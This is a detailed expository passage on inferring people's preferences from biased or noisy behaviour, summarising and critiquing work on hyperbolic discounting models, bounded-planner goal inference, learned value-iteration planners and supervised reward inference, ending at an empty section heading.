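The prior P(θ) treats the five unknowns as independent and makes every value within a chosen range equally likely. The program divides each range into a limited number of values and tries every combination. To find the probability that she prefers the café to the donut shop, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which the café has the higher reward, whatever her beliefs and biases.

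The simulated person is a short program written in WebPPL, a language that carries out the inference automatically. To add a bias to the list, a researcher has to change only that program.

### A walk past the donut shop

The map in the experiments is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes a donut shop, where she stops to eat. Her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, because the other donut shop is closer to where she starts. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

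Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how discounting could produce both routes. Suppose a donut gives a reward of 10 on arrival, and a meal at the café gives a reward of 24 one step after arrival, because its benefits take longer to appear. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps away and the other is 5. The café is 7 steps away by the direct route and 9 by the detour. With k = 1, a reward that arrives after t steps has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

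| Option | Value at the start | Value at the corner by the donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Café, direct route | 24/9 = 2.67 | 24/5 = 4.8 |
| Café, detour | 24/11 = 2.18 | – |
| Nearer donut shop | 10/5 = 2 | – |
| Donut shop on the direct route | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/2 = 5 |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the café because it has the highest value, but after four steps the donut is one step away and by then worth slightly more to her than the café. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth only 1.67 to her now. The detour is worth 2.18, so she takes it. If roadworks closed the detour, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, even though she gives the café the higher reward.

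These explanations work only if the café's reward is neither too low nor too high. If it is too low, both women go straight to the nearer donut shop. If it is high enough, both can walk past the donuts without stopping, so Beth doesn't need a detour. The limits depend on how strongly the women discount. The next table gives the café rewards that would produce each route if they made no random errors.

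| Discount strength k | Alice's route | Beth's route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 to 16 | none |
| 0.5 | 16.7 to 20 | none |
| 1 | 18 to 25 | 22 to 25 |
| 2 | 18.9 to 30 | 23.3 to 30 |

Evans and colleagues found the same trade-offs. From Alice's route, the program inferred that she was either very noisy or naive. If she was naive, the café's reward had to be slightly higher than the donut shop's. For Beth's route, the likely values of the café's reward rose with the discount strength. The route therefore constrains the combination of reward and bias more than it constrains either one alone.

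Beth's beliefs affect the rewards the program infers in a different way. When the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, her detour could also be a failed attempt to get noodles. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route suggests a high reward for noodles. If she thought it was closed, her route is equally likely whatever reward she gives to noodles, so it provides no evidence about that reward.

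### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In another test, Evans and colleagues gave the program three episodes from the life of one person. She ate at a donut shop in two and took Beth's detour to the café in the third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as a random error, which made its predictions of her future choices very uncertain.

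The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior for noise, because the three episodes do not determine how noisy her choices are. If people often make large random errors, a donut lover could end up at the café by accident. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability that she preferred the café rose above 0.59.

Uniform priors also affect the answer. Suppose a researcher starts by treating the four discount strengths in the table as equally likely, and every café reward from 0 to 40 as equally likely. After seeing Alice's route, she would give k = 2 a probability of 50% and k = 0.25 a probability of 4%, because about 11 of the 40 points of reward fit the route when k = 2 and only 1 fits when k = 0.25. If she had stopped the range at 20, k = 0.5 would have been the most probable at 45%, and k = 2 would have had 15%.

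The scale on which the prior is uniform also matters. If the prior is uniform over the probability that Beth gives to the noodle shop being open, there is a 15% chance that she is more than 85% sure. Evans and colleagues plot this belief on a logarithmic scale from 0.0067 to 1. A prior that was uniform on that scale would assign only about 3% to the same range, making the failed trip for noodles a much less likely explanation from the start.

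### Comparing the program with human judges

Nobody can ask Alice and Beth what they prefer, so human judges provided the standard in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier episodes that suggested she liked the café best. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. Although the explanations came from a pilot study in which people had written their own, the raters did not have to think of temptation themselves.

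In the second experiment, people got no background information and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences did better here than those based on temptation. One judge suggested that Alice didn't know there was a closer donut shop. Others thought that she might like the second shop's donuts more, or that Beth had gone for noodles and found the shop closed. People therefore explained the same routes differently depending on what they already knew about the walker.

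Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and translated these into the program's terms. For example, they counted Beth as falsely believing that the noodle shop was open if she gave this a probability above 0.85. They then calculated how likely each route was, on average, among simulated people who fitted each description. The program and the judges had the same top three categories. This is weak evidence of agreement, since the only remaining category was "other", but it shows that most people's explanations were of kinds the program could represent.

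The program gave temptation a low score because temptation explains Alice's choice only if the rewards fall in a narrow range. In the invented example with k = 1, she would go to the donut shop by that route for only 7 points of the 40-point range of café rewards. An explanation that works for many different rewards has a higher average score. The low score is a good reason to doubt temptation only if the ranges in the prior are realistic.

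In a third experiment, 50 people saw the same three episodes as the program, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 59%, but that figure is one program's confidence rather than a share of answers. If all 50 people had been 59% confident and had picked the more likely answer, all of them would have chosen the café. The reported margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the range includes the even split that guessing would produce. The usual formula for 50 independent answers gives a margin of about 14 points. Still, if people had assumed that the walker preferred the place where she ate most often, almost all of them would have chosen the donut shop.

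These experiments test whether the program explains behaviour the way people do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they are evidence about which normative assumptions people share. They cannot show that either the judges or the program would infer a real person's preferences correctly, because the researchers drew the routes and these did not reflect anyone's real preferences.

### What goes on the list

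Using a list avoids the problem that any reward can fit any behaviour, because the list excludes most of the planners that make this possible. It contains no planner that seeks the lowest reward. The closest it comes to a planner that ignores reward is a person with a very low β, whose choices are almost random and who would be unlikely to make a purposeful detour. The program learns a type and a few numbers from the data. The researchers supply everything else, including the shape of the discount curve, the form of the noise and the range of each prior.

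Choosing the list is hard because biases differ in kind. In this program, a false belief is a set of probabilities, discount strength is a number, and naivety is a mistake about one's own future choices. The forum post *What are biases, anyway?* describes many ways of building simple agents with preferences and biases, and concludes that none of them seems very universal.

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper by Evans and Goodman, looked at another group of candidates. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller and two colleagues, explains how to model bounded agents. It distinguishes biases, which are peculiar to humans, from bounds, which come from limited time and memory and affect any agent facing a hard enough problem. For example, someone with limited memory who explores a new city forgets where most of the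 restaurants are and may later take an inefficient route to one.

The textbook adds a cut-off C to the list of unknowns. In one version, the person is a myopic planner who considers only the next C steps. In the other, she plans as though she will stop learning from what she sees after C steps. A diner who counts only her next meal has no reason to try an unfamiliar restaurant just to find out whether it is good. A program that assumes she plans for the long term could wrongly infer that she dislikes the restaurant.

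The textbook also uses a similar pair of models for a procrastinator like Steinhardt and Evans's. Both models treat the cost of doing the work and the cost of each day's delay as known, and infer the reward for finishing and the amount of noise. The model that allows naive hyperbolic discounting also infers the discount strength. The fixed costs provide a unit for measuring the reward, but a researcher studying a real person would have to find some way to determine them. Neither model allows for the person waiting because the work might be easier tomorrow, which can be a good reason to delay.

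### Inferring goals from unfinished plans

A strict cut-off on planning does not work well when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, because someone who cannot see as far as the reward would have no reason to start. People facing such a task usually plan part of the way and then replan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a planner that works like this and used it to infer people's goals.

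One test problem is a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent wants one of the gems, and the program has to work out which. This is simpler than inferring a full reward function, because there are only three possible answers.

The simulated agent starts by drawing a random limit on how many positions it will consider. It then searches through possible moves, tending to explore positions that seem to offer a short route to the goal:

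P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

Here f(s) is the number of steps needed to reach s plus the estimated distance from s to the goal, and γ controls how random the search is. When the agent reaches its limit, it follows the plan to the last position it explored. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. With Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard settings, the agent considers 38 positions on average before it stops searching.

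This planner can make irreversible mistakes. In one example, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. A method that assumes the goal is always achievable cannot explain this behavior. The new program still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because a short search could easily have produced that plan.

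The program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As it observes the agent's moves, it gives more weight to guesses that predicted them and extends any plan that has run out. This takes much less computation than working out the best action in every position for every goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at regular points in ten sequences of moves, six of which included failures or inefficient plans. The new program's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard program that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one sequence, the agent walked back for a key that it had passed earlier and that it needed for the blue gem. People and the new program switched to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann program still gave a high probability to the yellow one, because going back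 is not very surprising if every step can be a random slip.

The agents in the larger tests were simulated, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew their true goals. In the maze, the new program ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after seeing a quarter of the moves. A Boltzmann program did so in 44%, with its calculations made easier by giving it in advance the positions the agents would visit. After three quarters of the moves, the Boltzmann program was ahead, with 80% against 74%, and it also led at that point in the other three test problems. Without the extra help, it could not finish its calculations in the maze and did no better than chance. The new program's more realistic planner therefore made inference faster and often allowed earlier conclusions, but it was not more accurate once most of the behaviour was visible.

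The simulated agents that planned inefficiently used the same planner and settings as the program, which favoured the program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested it on moves by five people. Three-quarters of the way through the moves, it identified 79% of their goals in the maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks, compared with 33% and 20% by chance. Its accuracy in the maze fell to 53% for simulated agents that considered only about 8 positions on average, partly because their behaviour was more random and so harder to interpret.

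In all these tests, the program inferred the agent's goal and plan. It did not learn how persistent the agent was or how randomly the agent searched, because the researchers had fixed those settings.

### Choosing tasks that reveal a bias

Some situations reveal more about a bias than others. If Alice's route had not passed a donut shop, she would have walked to the café without stopping, and the researcher would have learned little about her discounting. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, looked for a way to choose informative tasks before collecting data.

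They score each possible task ξ by its expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)]

H measures uncertainty about θ, and is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. The researchers simulate many people with different values of θ, generate data D from each, and calculate how much uncertainty would remain on average after seeing the data. The best task is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty.

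The tasks were versions of Mouselab-MDP, a game that psychologists use to study planning. The player tries to find the path with the highest total reward through a branching tree. The rewards start out hidden, and the player loses a point for each one they click to uncover. Each click therefore shows what the player thought was worth knowing, which reveals much more than an ordinary record of behaviour.

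Dubey and colleagues simulated six kinds of player, who looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five rewards they had uncovered. For each tree, the researchers measured how often exact Bayesian inference identified the right kind of player.

| Depth of tree | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 88% |

All six kinds of player behaved almost identically in the shallowest tree, so the program did no better than chance at telling them apart. No amount of data from that tree would have helped much, but a deeper tree made most of the players easy to identify.

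Which tree was best depended on the measure. When only the planning horizon was unknown, a tree of depth 6 had the highest expected information gain, but a tree of depth 5 was better at separating the two horizons that were hardest to tell apart. With the shallowest tree, the data left the program's probabilities unchanged, and it was right only one time in six. It seems to have identified every player as the simplest of the six kinds, with the shortest horizon and smallest memory. That would explain why it was always right about players of that kind, a result that Dubey and colleagues take as a sign that small tasks can be enough for simple strategies.

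Calculating the expected information gain exactly takes a lot of computing, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. The network ranked the trees in the right order. So did the simple rule of choosing the largest tree in this comparison, though Dubey and colleagues expect such rules to fail when tasks differ in more than size.

The results show that a well-chosen task can reveal how far ahead someone plans and how much they remember, provided the list of possible players is right. Every simulated player came from that list, and no humans took part. The researchers also knew what each player wanted, since they had set the rewards and the cost of a click. If the cost of clicking were unknown, a player who uncovered few rewards might be short-sighted or plan well but find clicking tedious.

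## Simulations that learn the whole planning process

A list of biases helps only if the person's actual bias is on it. Shah and colleagues give the example of the student who misses her deadline. If hyperbolic discounting is the only bias a program can consider, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this inference could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

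They therefore tried to do without a list by training a neural network to imitate the planner, including any errors, and then using the network to infer the rewards. Because behaviour alone is compatible with any reward, they still had to make some assumption, and their experiments compare two possible ones.

### A neural network built like a planner

The network has to take in a map and a reward function and produce a policy. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, which Aviv Tamar and four colleagues introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). Value iteration is a standard way of solving the Bellman equation. It starts by giving every state a value V of zero, and then repeats two steps:

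Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

With each repetition, a reward affects the values of squares one move further away. For example, a corridor might have four squares, with a reward of 10 for every step spent in the last one, γ = 0.9 and no slips. After one repetition, only the last square has a positive value. After two, the third square has a value of 9. After three, the second square has a value of 8.1, but the first is still at zero, so a planner that stopped there would rate leaving the first square no higher than staying in it.

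On a grid, the first step has the same form as a convolution, an operation from image recognition that gives each square a weighted sum of the numbers around it. The weights correspond to discounted transition probabilities. The second step picks the largest of several numbers, which image-recognition networks also commonly do. A value iteration network repeats the two steps a fixed number of times, with weights learned in training. The right weights make the network plan well, while others might make it plan as though moves were more reliable than they are, or as though distant rewards hardly mattered.

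A computer can calculate how a small change in any weight, or in any reward, would alter the policy that comes out. It can therefore use gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce an error. The error here is

loss = −Σ π(a | s) log f(a | s)

where π is the agent's real policy, f is the network's prediction, and the sum runs over all squares and actions. If the rewards stay fixed and the weights change, the network learns to plan like the agent. If the weights stay fixed and the rewards change, the computer runs the planner backwards, looking for rewards that would have made this planner behave as the agent did. It can also adjust both at once.

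### Two algorithms and their assumptions

Both algorithms assume that the agent plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In the program, it means only that a single network has to account for the behaviour in every grid. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah said that he could not define the assumption formally, because a planner that follows one rule in one room and an unrelated rule in the next is technically still a single planner. He actually needed the planner to be simple, and he relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

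That is not enough to determine the reward, because a planner that always seeks the lowest reward can be just as simple and consistent. Each algorithm therefore adds a second assumption.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the researcher knows the agent's true rewards in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks using the known rewards, then freezes the network and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks by gradient descent. If agents in the known tasks often settle for a reward of 5 on their way to a reward of 10, the network learns to do the same. When a similar agent stops at a small reward in another task, the algorithm need not rule out a larger one further on.

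Algorithm 2 assumes that the agent is close to optimal, and needs no known rewards. It has five steps:

1. Generate random grids with random rewards.
2. Calculate the optimal policy for each of them with ordinary value iteration.
3. Train the network to imitate those policies.
4. Freeze the network and use it to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the real agent's behaviour.
5. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit that behaviour better.

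The last step doesn't measure how far the network has moved from optimal planning. The algorithm relies on gradient descent settling on a solution near its starting point, and how near depends on the size of the adjustments and how long training continues. Filan suggested penalizing movement away from the optimal network's weights, and Shah agreed that this would probably be better. Shah had relied on the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

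### Twelve simulated agents

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random grids of 14 by 14 squares. Walls covered at most half of each grid, and seven squares had positive or negative rewards. An agent could move in four directions or stay where it was, and it sometimes slipped sideways when it moved.

One agent was optimal, and the other five were biased: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, an overconfident agent and an underconfident agent. The overconfident agent overestimated how likely its moves were to succeed, so it took short routes past dangerous squares. The underconfident agent took long detours around them. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve agents.

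Every method received 8,000 policies from one kind of agent. Algorithm 1 had the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 had no true rewards, but it generated another 7,000 policies from an optimal agent for its first three steps. Each policy specified what the agent would do in every square, which is far more than anyone could record about a person. Each grid had at least 98 open squares, so Algorithm 1 learned the planner from at least 686,000 choices by agents whose rewards were known.

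For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann-rational one, the usual assumptions in IRL, then froze it and used it to infer rewards. These versions share the network's flaws, so any difference in their scores comes from the assumption about the agent. Another version replaced the network with an exact planner, a form of value iteration with a smoothed maximum so that gradient descent can be used.

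The table shows the average percentage of the available reward that an optimal planner collects when it follows the inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues ran each test ten times. The last column gives the average share of moves that each version predicted correctly in new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places.

| Method | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve | Moves predicted |
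|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 60.0 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 61.2 |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Network assuming optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Algorithm 2 without its near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 69.1 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 24.1 |

### Learning the noise and learning the bias

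Both algorithms beat both usual assumptions on average, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But most of the improvement comes from learning how noisy the agents are, rather than how they are biased. For agents without noise, Algorithm 1 does no better than the network that assumes optimality. That network fails when there is noise, collecting only 8.5% of the reward for the unbiased Boltzmann agent, presumably because it infers rewards from random steps as if they were deliberate.

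A researcher who chose between the two usual assumptions knowing only whether an agent was noisy would average 85.7%. Algorithm 2 scores less than one point above that, and Algorithm 1 about four points above it. Algorithm 1's advantage comes from two agents, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scores 98.5% for the naive one and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, while the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality scores 77.3% and 74.5%. For the other four noisy agents, both methods score 89%.

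The large improvement for those two agents is the experiment's best evidence that the network learned a systematic bias. But part of the improvement may come from learning how noisy the agents are. Hyperbolic weights change how much the values of different actions differ, and the Boltzmann formula uses those differences to determine how randomly an agent acts. A network that learned only the right amount of randomness for these agents might also have improved on the standard assumption.

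The same two agents account for Algorithm 1's lead over Algorithm 2. On the other ten, Algorithm 2 is slightly ahead, 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah told AXRP that he had expected known rewards to help much more, because they give the program some ground truth about the biases. The paper's explanation is that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting near optimal planning, which describes most of these agents well, while Algorithm 1 has to learn to plan from the agents' behaviour alone.

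The test also left little room for improvement. As Shah explained in the interview, the score depends mainly on finding the one square with the highest reward. An agent that eventually goes there and stays shows which square it is, even if it takes a strange route. The exact planner ignores all five biases, yet it collects 96% to 99% of the reward for four of the five biased agents without noise. Its score falls to 87.5% only for the myopic agent, which may never notice the best square. A perfect model of the other four biases could therefore have raised the score by at most four percentage points. Learning biases might help much more in a task where they changed the agent's destination as well as its route.

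### Better predictions from arbitrary rewards

Algorithm 2 without steps 1 to 4 is the version mentioned earlier that predicted moves best but recovered almost no reward. It uses the same data, kind of network and loss as the full algorithm, but starts from a random network and random rewards. Planning with the rewards it inferred worked no better than planning with randomly chosen ones, which would collect roughly nothing on average because positive and negative rewards are about equally common in these grids.

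Dropping the near-optimal start raises the share of correctly predicted moves for the optimal agent from 64% to 72%. This result reflects the identifiability problem. The loss compares the agent's policy with the one produced by the network and rewards together, and many combinations of the two produce nearly the same policy. Gradient descent moves towards whichever combination is easiest to reach. If it starts from a planner that seeks rewards, it tends to reach combinations in which the rewards mean what they should. From a random network, it can instead use the numbers in the reward map as a code for the agent's moves, which the loss doesn't penalise. More freedom to choose this code can also let the program fit the moves more closely, which may be why the predictions improved.

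The program found rewards that had almost nothing to do with the true ones. The average score would also be near zero if the program had found the true rewards in half of the runs and their exact opposites in the other half. But all the grids in a run share one planner, so they would all be right or all be reversed, and the scores would swing between large positive and large negative numbers. The reported margin is only 3.7 points, so the theorem's most alarming case, in which a helper pursues the exact opposite of what someone wants, did not occur here.

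Oddly, the score is 2.6, with the same margin of 3.7, for all twelve agents. Either the inferred rewards hardly depended on which agent the program was watching, or the published table contains a mistake. The conclusion does not depend on this column, because Shah and colleagues also tried a version that adjusted the network and the rewards in turn instead of together, and its scores without the near-optimal start ranged from −8.7% to −0.8%.

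The other four versions of the network in the table all predicted between 58% and 62% of moves, but the reward they collected ranged from 67% to 89.5%, so accuracy would not have helped much in choosing among them either.

### Whether approximate planning costs more than learning gains

The paper concludes mainly that learning the planner brings some benefit, but that the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner is much larger. Shah and colleagues base this on the optimal agent without noise, for which the exact planner collects 98.1% of the reward and Algorithm 1 collects 86.9%, about 11 percentage points less. The text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the full table of results lists that figure for the version that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn. The table gives 88.5% for joint training, which is how the paper defines Algorithm 2.

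"Dwarfs" seems too strong. Across all twelve agents, Algorithm 1 gains an average of 10 points over the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality and 22 points over the one that assumes optimality. The optimal agent is also the most favourable case for the exact planner, since it has no bias or noise.

The comparison does hold for the other agents without noise. The exact planner beats both algorithms on all six, by about nine points on average. With noise, its average drops to 48%, and it collects less than half of the reward for four of the six agents, with 8.7% for the unbiased Boltzmann agent. The network that assumes optimality does about equally badly on that agent and on the noisy overconfident one, and collects only about half of the reward for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. This suggests that the problem is a wrong assumption about noise rather than exact planning itself.

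Over all twelve agents, the exact planner does worse than either learning algorithm. It is the better choice if the researcher knows roughly how noisy the agent is, but it is risky otherwise. The published results do not include the most useful comparison, which would be with an exact planner that had the right amount of noise for each noisy agent. Shah told AXRP that an exact Boltzmann model would do better than a network trained to imitate one, which is plausible but has not been shown.

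Some of the network's losses came from its short planning horizon. It repeated the two steps of value iteration ten times, so information about a reward could spread only about ten squares. The farthest corner is 14 moves from the centre of the grid, even without walls. Shah thought this horizon was too short for the network to represent optimal planning exactly. He also described trying to work out by hand which weights would make the network plan optimally, because it was learning badly and he did not understand why. He found that no such weights existed. The trained network worked much better after he added another layer to the part that processes the rewards.

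More repetitions would extend the horizon but require more memory. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) explains that the computer has to store the result of every repetition to calculate the adjustments. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that a trained value iteration network often gave a square other than the goal a higher value than all its neighbours, and the simulated robot stopped there. Such a network would misinterpret an agent that did not stop there. Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as planners of this kind improved.

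### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Algorithm 1 learns how rewards lead to behaviour, then has to work backwards from behaviour to rewards. If a researcher already has examples of behaviour with known rewards, a program could learn this second step directly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposed this approach, and a revised version appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

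Their program contains no planner. For each training task, it receives some recordings of behaviour, τ₁ to τₙ, and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network, f, condenses the recordings into a short list of numbers. Another, g, takes this list and a state s and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τₙ)) − R(s))²

The labelled states can be ones the person never visited. These are often better to label, because a machine that later pursues the inferred reward may reach states the person never did.

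The prediction that minimises a squared error is an average. Suppose that 70% of the people who take a certain walk in the training data give the café a reward of 10 and the donut shop 0, and that the other 30% have the opposite preference. After seeing someone take this walk, a well-trained program predicts 7 for the café and 3 for the donut shop. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that the predictions approach such averages as the number of training tasks grows, and that acting on them is the best anyone can do with the behaviour available. The second part follows because total reward is a sum, so the order of averaging and adding makes no difference:

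E[Σ γ^t R(sₜ)] = Σ γ^t E[R(sₜ)]

A plan that maximises the right-hand side, which contains only average rewards, also maximises the expected total on the left.

The theorem does not guarantee that the program will find the true reward. If a reward function and its negative were equally common among people who behave in a certain way, the program would predict zero everywhere. The labels normally distinguish the two, as the known rewards do in Algorithm 1. The theorem also assumes that the rewards vary continuously from state to state and that the networks can represent the right answer. Finally, it assumes that training finds the best possible weights and that the labelled states cover every part of the environment, neither of which anyone can guarantee in practice.

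Schwarzer and colleagues then reran the 2019 experiment with 30 repetitions. They trained their program on 5,000 grids with known rewards, used another 2,000 to decide when to stop training, and inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The total number of grids was the same as for Algorithm 1. The program took in the agent's whole policy and produced a map of rewards. For all twelve agents, it came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1.

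When rewards are known, a neural network can learn to correct for these biases and this noise with almost no loss, so the losses in 2019 came from the particular method. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the difficulty came from approximating a planner and then inverting it. Their program also has the advantage of learning in training what reward maps usually look like, for example that exactly seven squares have a reward. Algorithm 1 has no such information when it infers rewards, so it may put any number in any square. The result doesn't help researchers without known rewards, the situation Algorithm 2 was meant for.

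### Circles around the wrong place

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their program on a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, a collection of tasks. In one task the arm had to reach a point in space, and in another it had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The researchers programmed some demonstrators to move at random most of the time, and others to go straight to a wrong place that had a fixed relation to the right one. The hardest kind of demonstrator started in a random position and drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal.

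The score is 1 if the arm or the object is at the goal throughout and 0 if it stays as far away as it started. In the reaching task, training on the rewards that the program inferred from the circling demonstrators scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for training on the true reward. Three standard methods that assume good demonstrations scored below zero because they led the arm away from the goal. In the picking task, the program saw only gestures, in which the arm moved towards the goal without touching the object. Its inferred rewards led to a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward.

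The program did better with demonstrators that were consistently wrong than with very noisy ones. A systematic bias need not make rewards harder to infer once the program knows it. Someone who always points to the mirror image of the goal gives as much information as someone who points to the goal, if the observer has learned the rule. But random movements destroy information that no model of the demonstrator can restore.

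Learning the rule takes a great deal of labelled data, especially for the picking task. These are the scores with the circling demonstrators.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The last row represents 12.8 million labelled states. Schwarzer and colleagues think people could collect enough labels by hand for simple tasks such as reaching. The picking task is harder because its reward jumps when the object arrives, which also violates the theorem's continuity assumption. The network tended to model this jump well but, as a result, modelled the smaller rewards for approaching and grasping the object poorly, so arms trained on the inferred reward often failed to grasp anything.

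Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states, where the program sometimes predicted a high reward by mistake and the arm learned to go there. A planner searches for the highest reward, so it also finds the worst of these errors. Variants that predicted the position of the goal or the right action, instead of the reward, were less vulnerable. With 80 training tasks, the version that predicted the goal scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for picking, but it works only if the researcher already knows that the task is to bring something to a point. Predicted actions stop being right when the environment changes, while an inferred reward can still be used to make a new plan.

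### When the person behaves differently

The program's corrections are valid only for people who behave like those in its training data. Schwarzer and colleagues state this as a condition of the theorem, which covers only new behaviour drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A program trained on demonstrators who circle the mirror image of the goal would send the arm to the wrong side for someone who circled the goal itself, and could do so with high confidence because its training data contained no exceptions.

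The 2019 algorithms depend on a similar condition, that the agent plans the same way in every task. The newer condition is stricter in that it also covers the rewards. The average of 7 for the café depends on how common each preference was among the people in the training data. If donut lovers are more common among the program's later users, the right average is different, even if everyone plans as before. Algorithm 1 stores the planner separately from the rewards, so in principle it could handle a change in what people want.

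The condition is hard to check for real people. The training data must come from tasks where somebody knows what the person wants, but the program is useful only in tasks where nobody does, and people may plan differently in the two. On the AXRP podcast, Filan mentioned that economists create known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. For anyone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas a second hundred dollars may be worth less than the first. This gives the researcher a reliable scale only if people treat small probabilities correctly, which is itself an assumption about their biases.

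Neither group of researchers tested its methods on people, and each of their simulated demonstrators kept to a single rule throughout.

### Shah's later view

Shah had doubts about the approach before the paper came out. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he placed the results "somewhere in the middle", though more on the negative side. Learning biases seemed to him a very hard problem, and he was not sure how to get around it, but he said the results did not prove that the approach could never work.

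Shah thought that people can infer what others want, even when their tastes differ, because they can use themselves as a model of the other person's planner. He is not good at dancing, but when he sees someone doing a lot of hip-hop he can tell that they probably like it, because he too does things that he likes. The method works less well between people who think differently. Shah had lived in both India and the United States and noticed that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations. He also suggested assumptions that a program might borrow from people, such as that someone chooses almost optimally when the consequences of an action are obvious, and is less likely to choose well as a task becomes more complicated.

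By the time of the AXRP interview two years later, he had given up the idea that first motivated the work, which was that a very capable AI system would maximise some fixed utility function, so the main problem was to give it the right one. Observing people had seemed a natural way to find that function. He was now fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he would not bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very advanced systems. He still wanted AI systems to infer what people want, but mostly in other ways. A system designing a city, for example, could read books on planning, survey the future residents and check its proposals with the person who requested them. He expected much less than a fifth of its information to come from watching people attempt the task.

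Shah and Filan also discussed a man who eats cake but wears a seat belt. Filan argued that a program would not infer from the cake that the man doesn't care about his life, because the seat belt shows that he does. Shah replied that a program that assumed perfect planning could explain both behaviors by distinguishing more kinds of outcome. It might infer that the man dislikes violent accidents but does not mind dying from the health effects of eating cake. Similarly, counting Nora's sleep tracker as part of the state made the greedy explanation of her evenings possible again.

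Filan asked whether uncertainty about biases was an argument for the Boltzmann model, which assumes little about them. Shah mostly agreed. He thought a useful model of a person has to give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely, and the Boltzmann model does both. But he expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases, and probably to infer the wrong reward when people's mistakes are systematic. If someone makes the same bad choice every time, then under the model either this is a long series of random mistakes or the person wanted the result, and the second explanation will usually be far more likely.

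## What happens when the assumed bias is wrong

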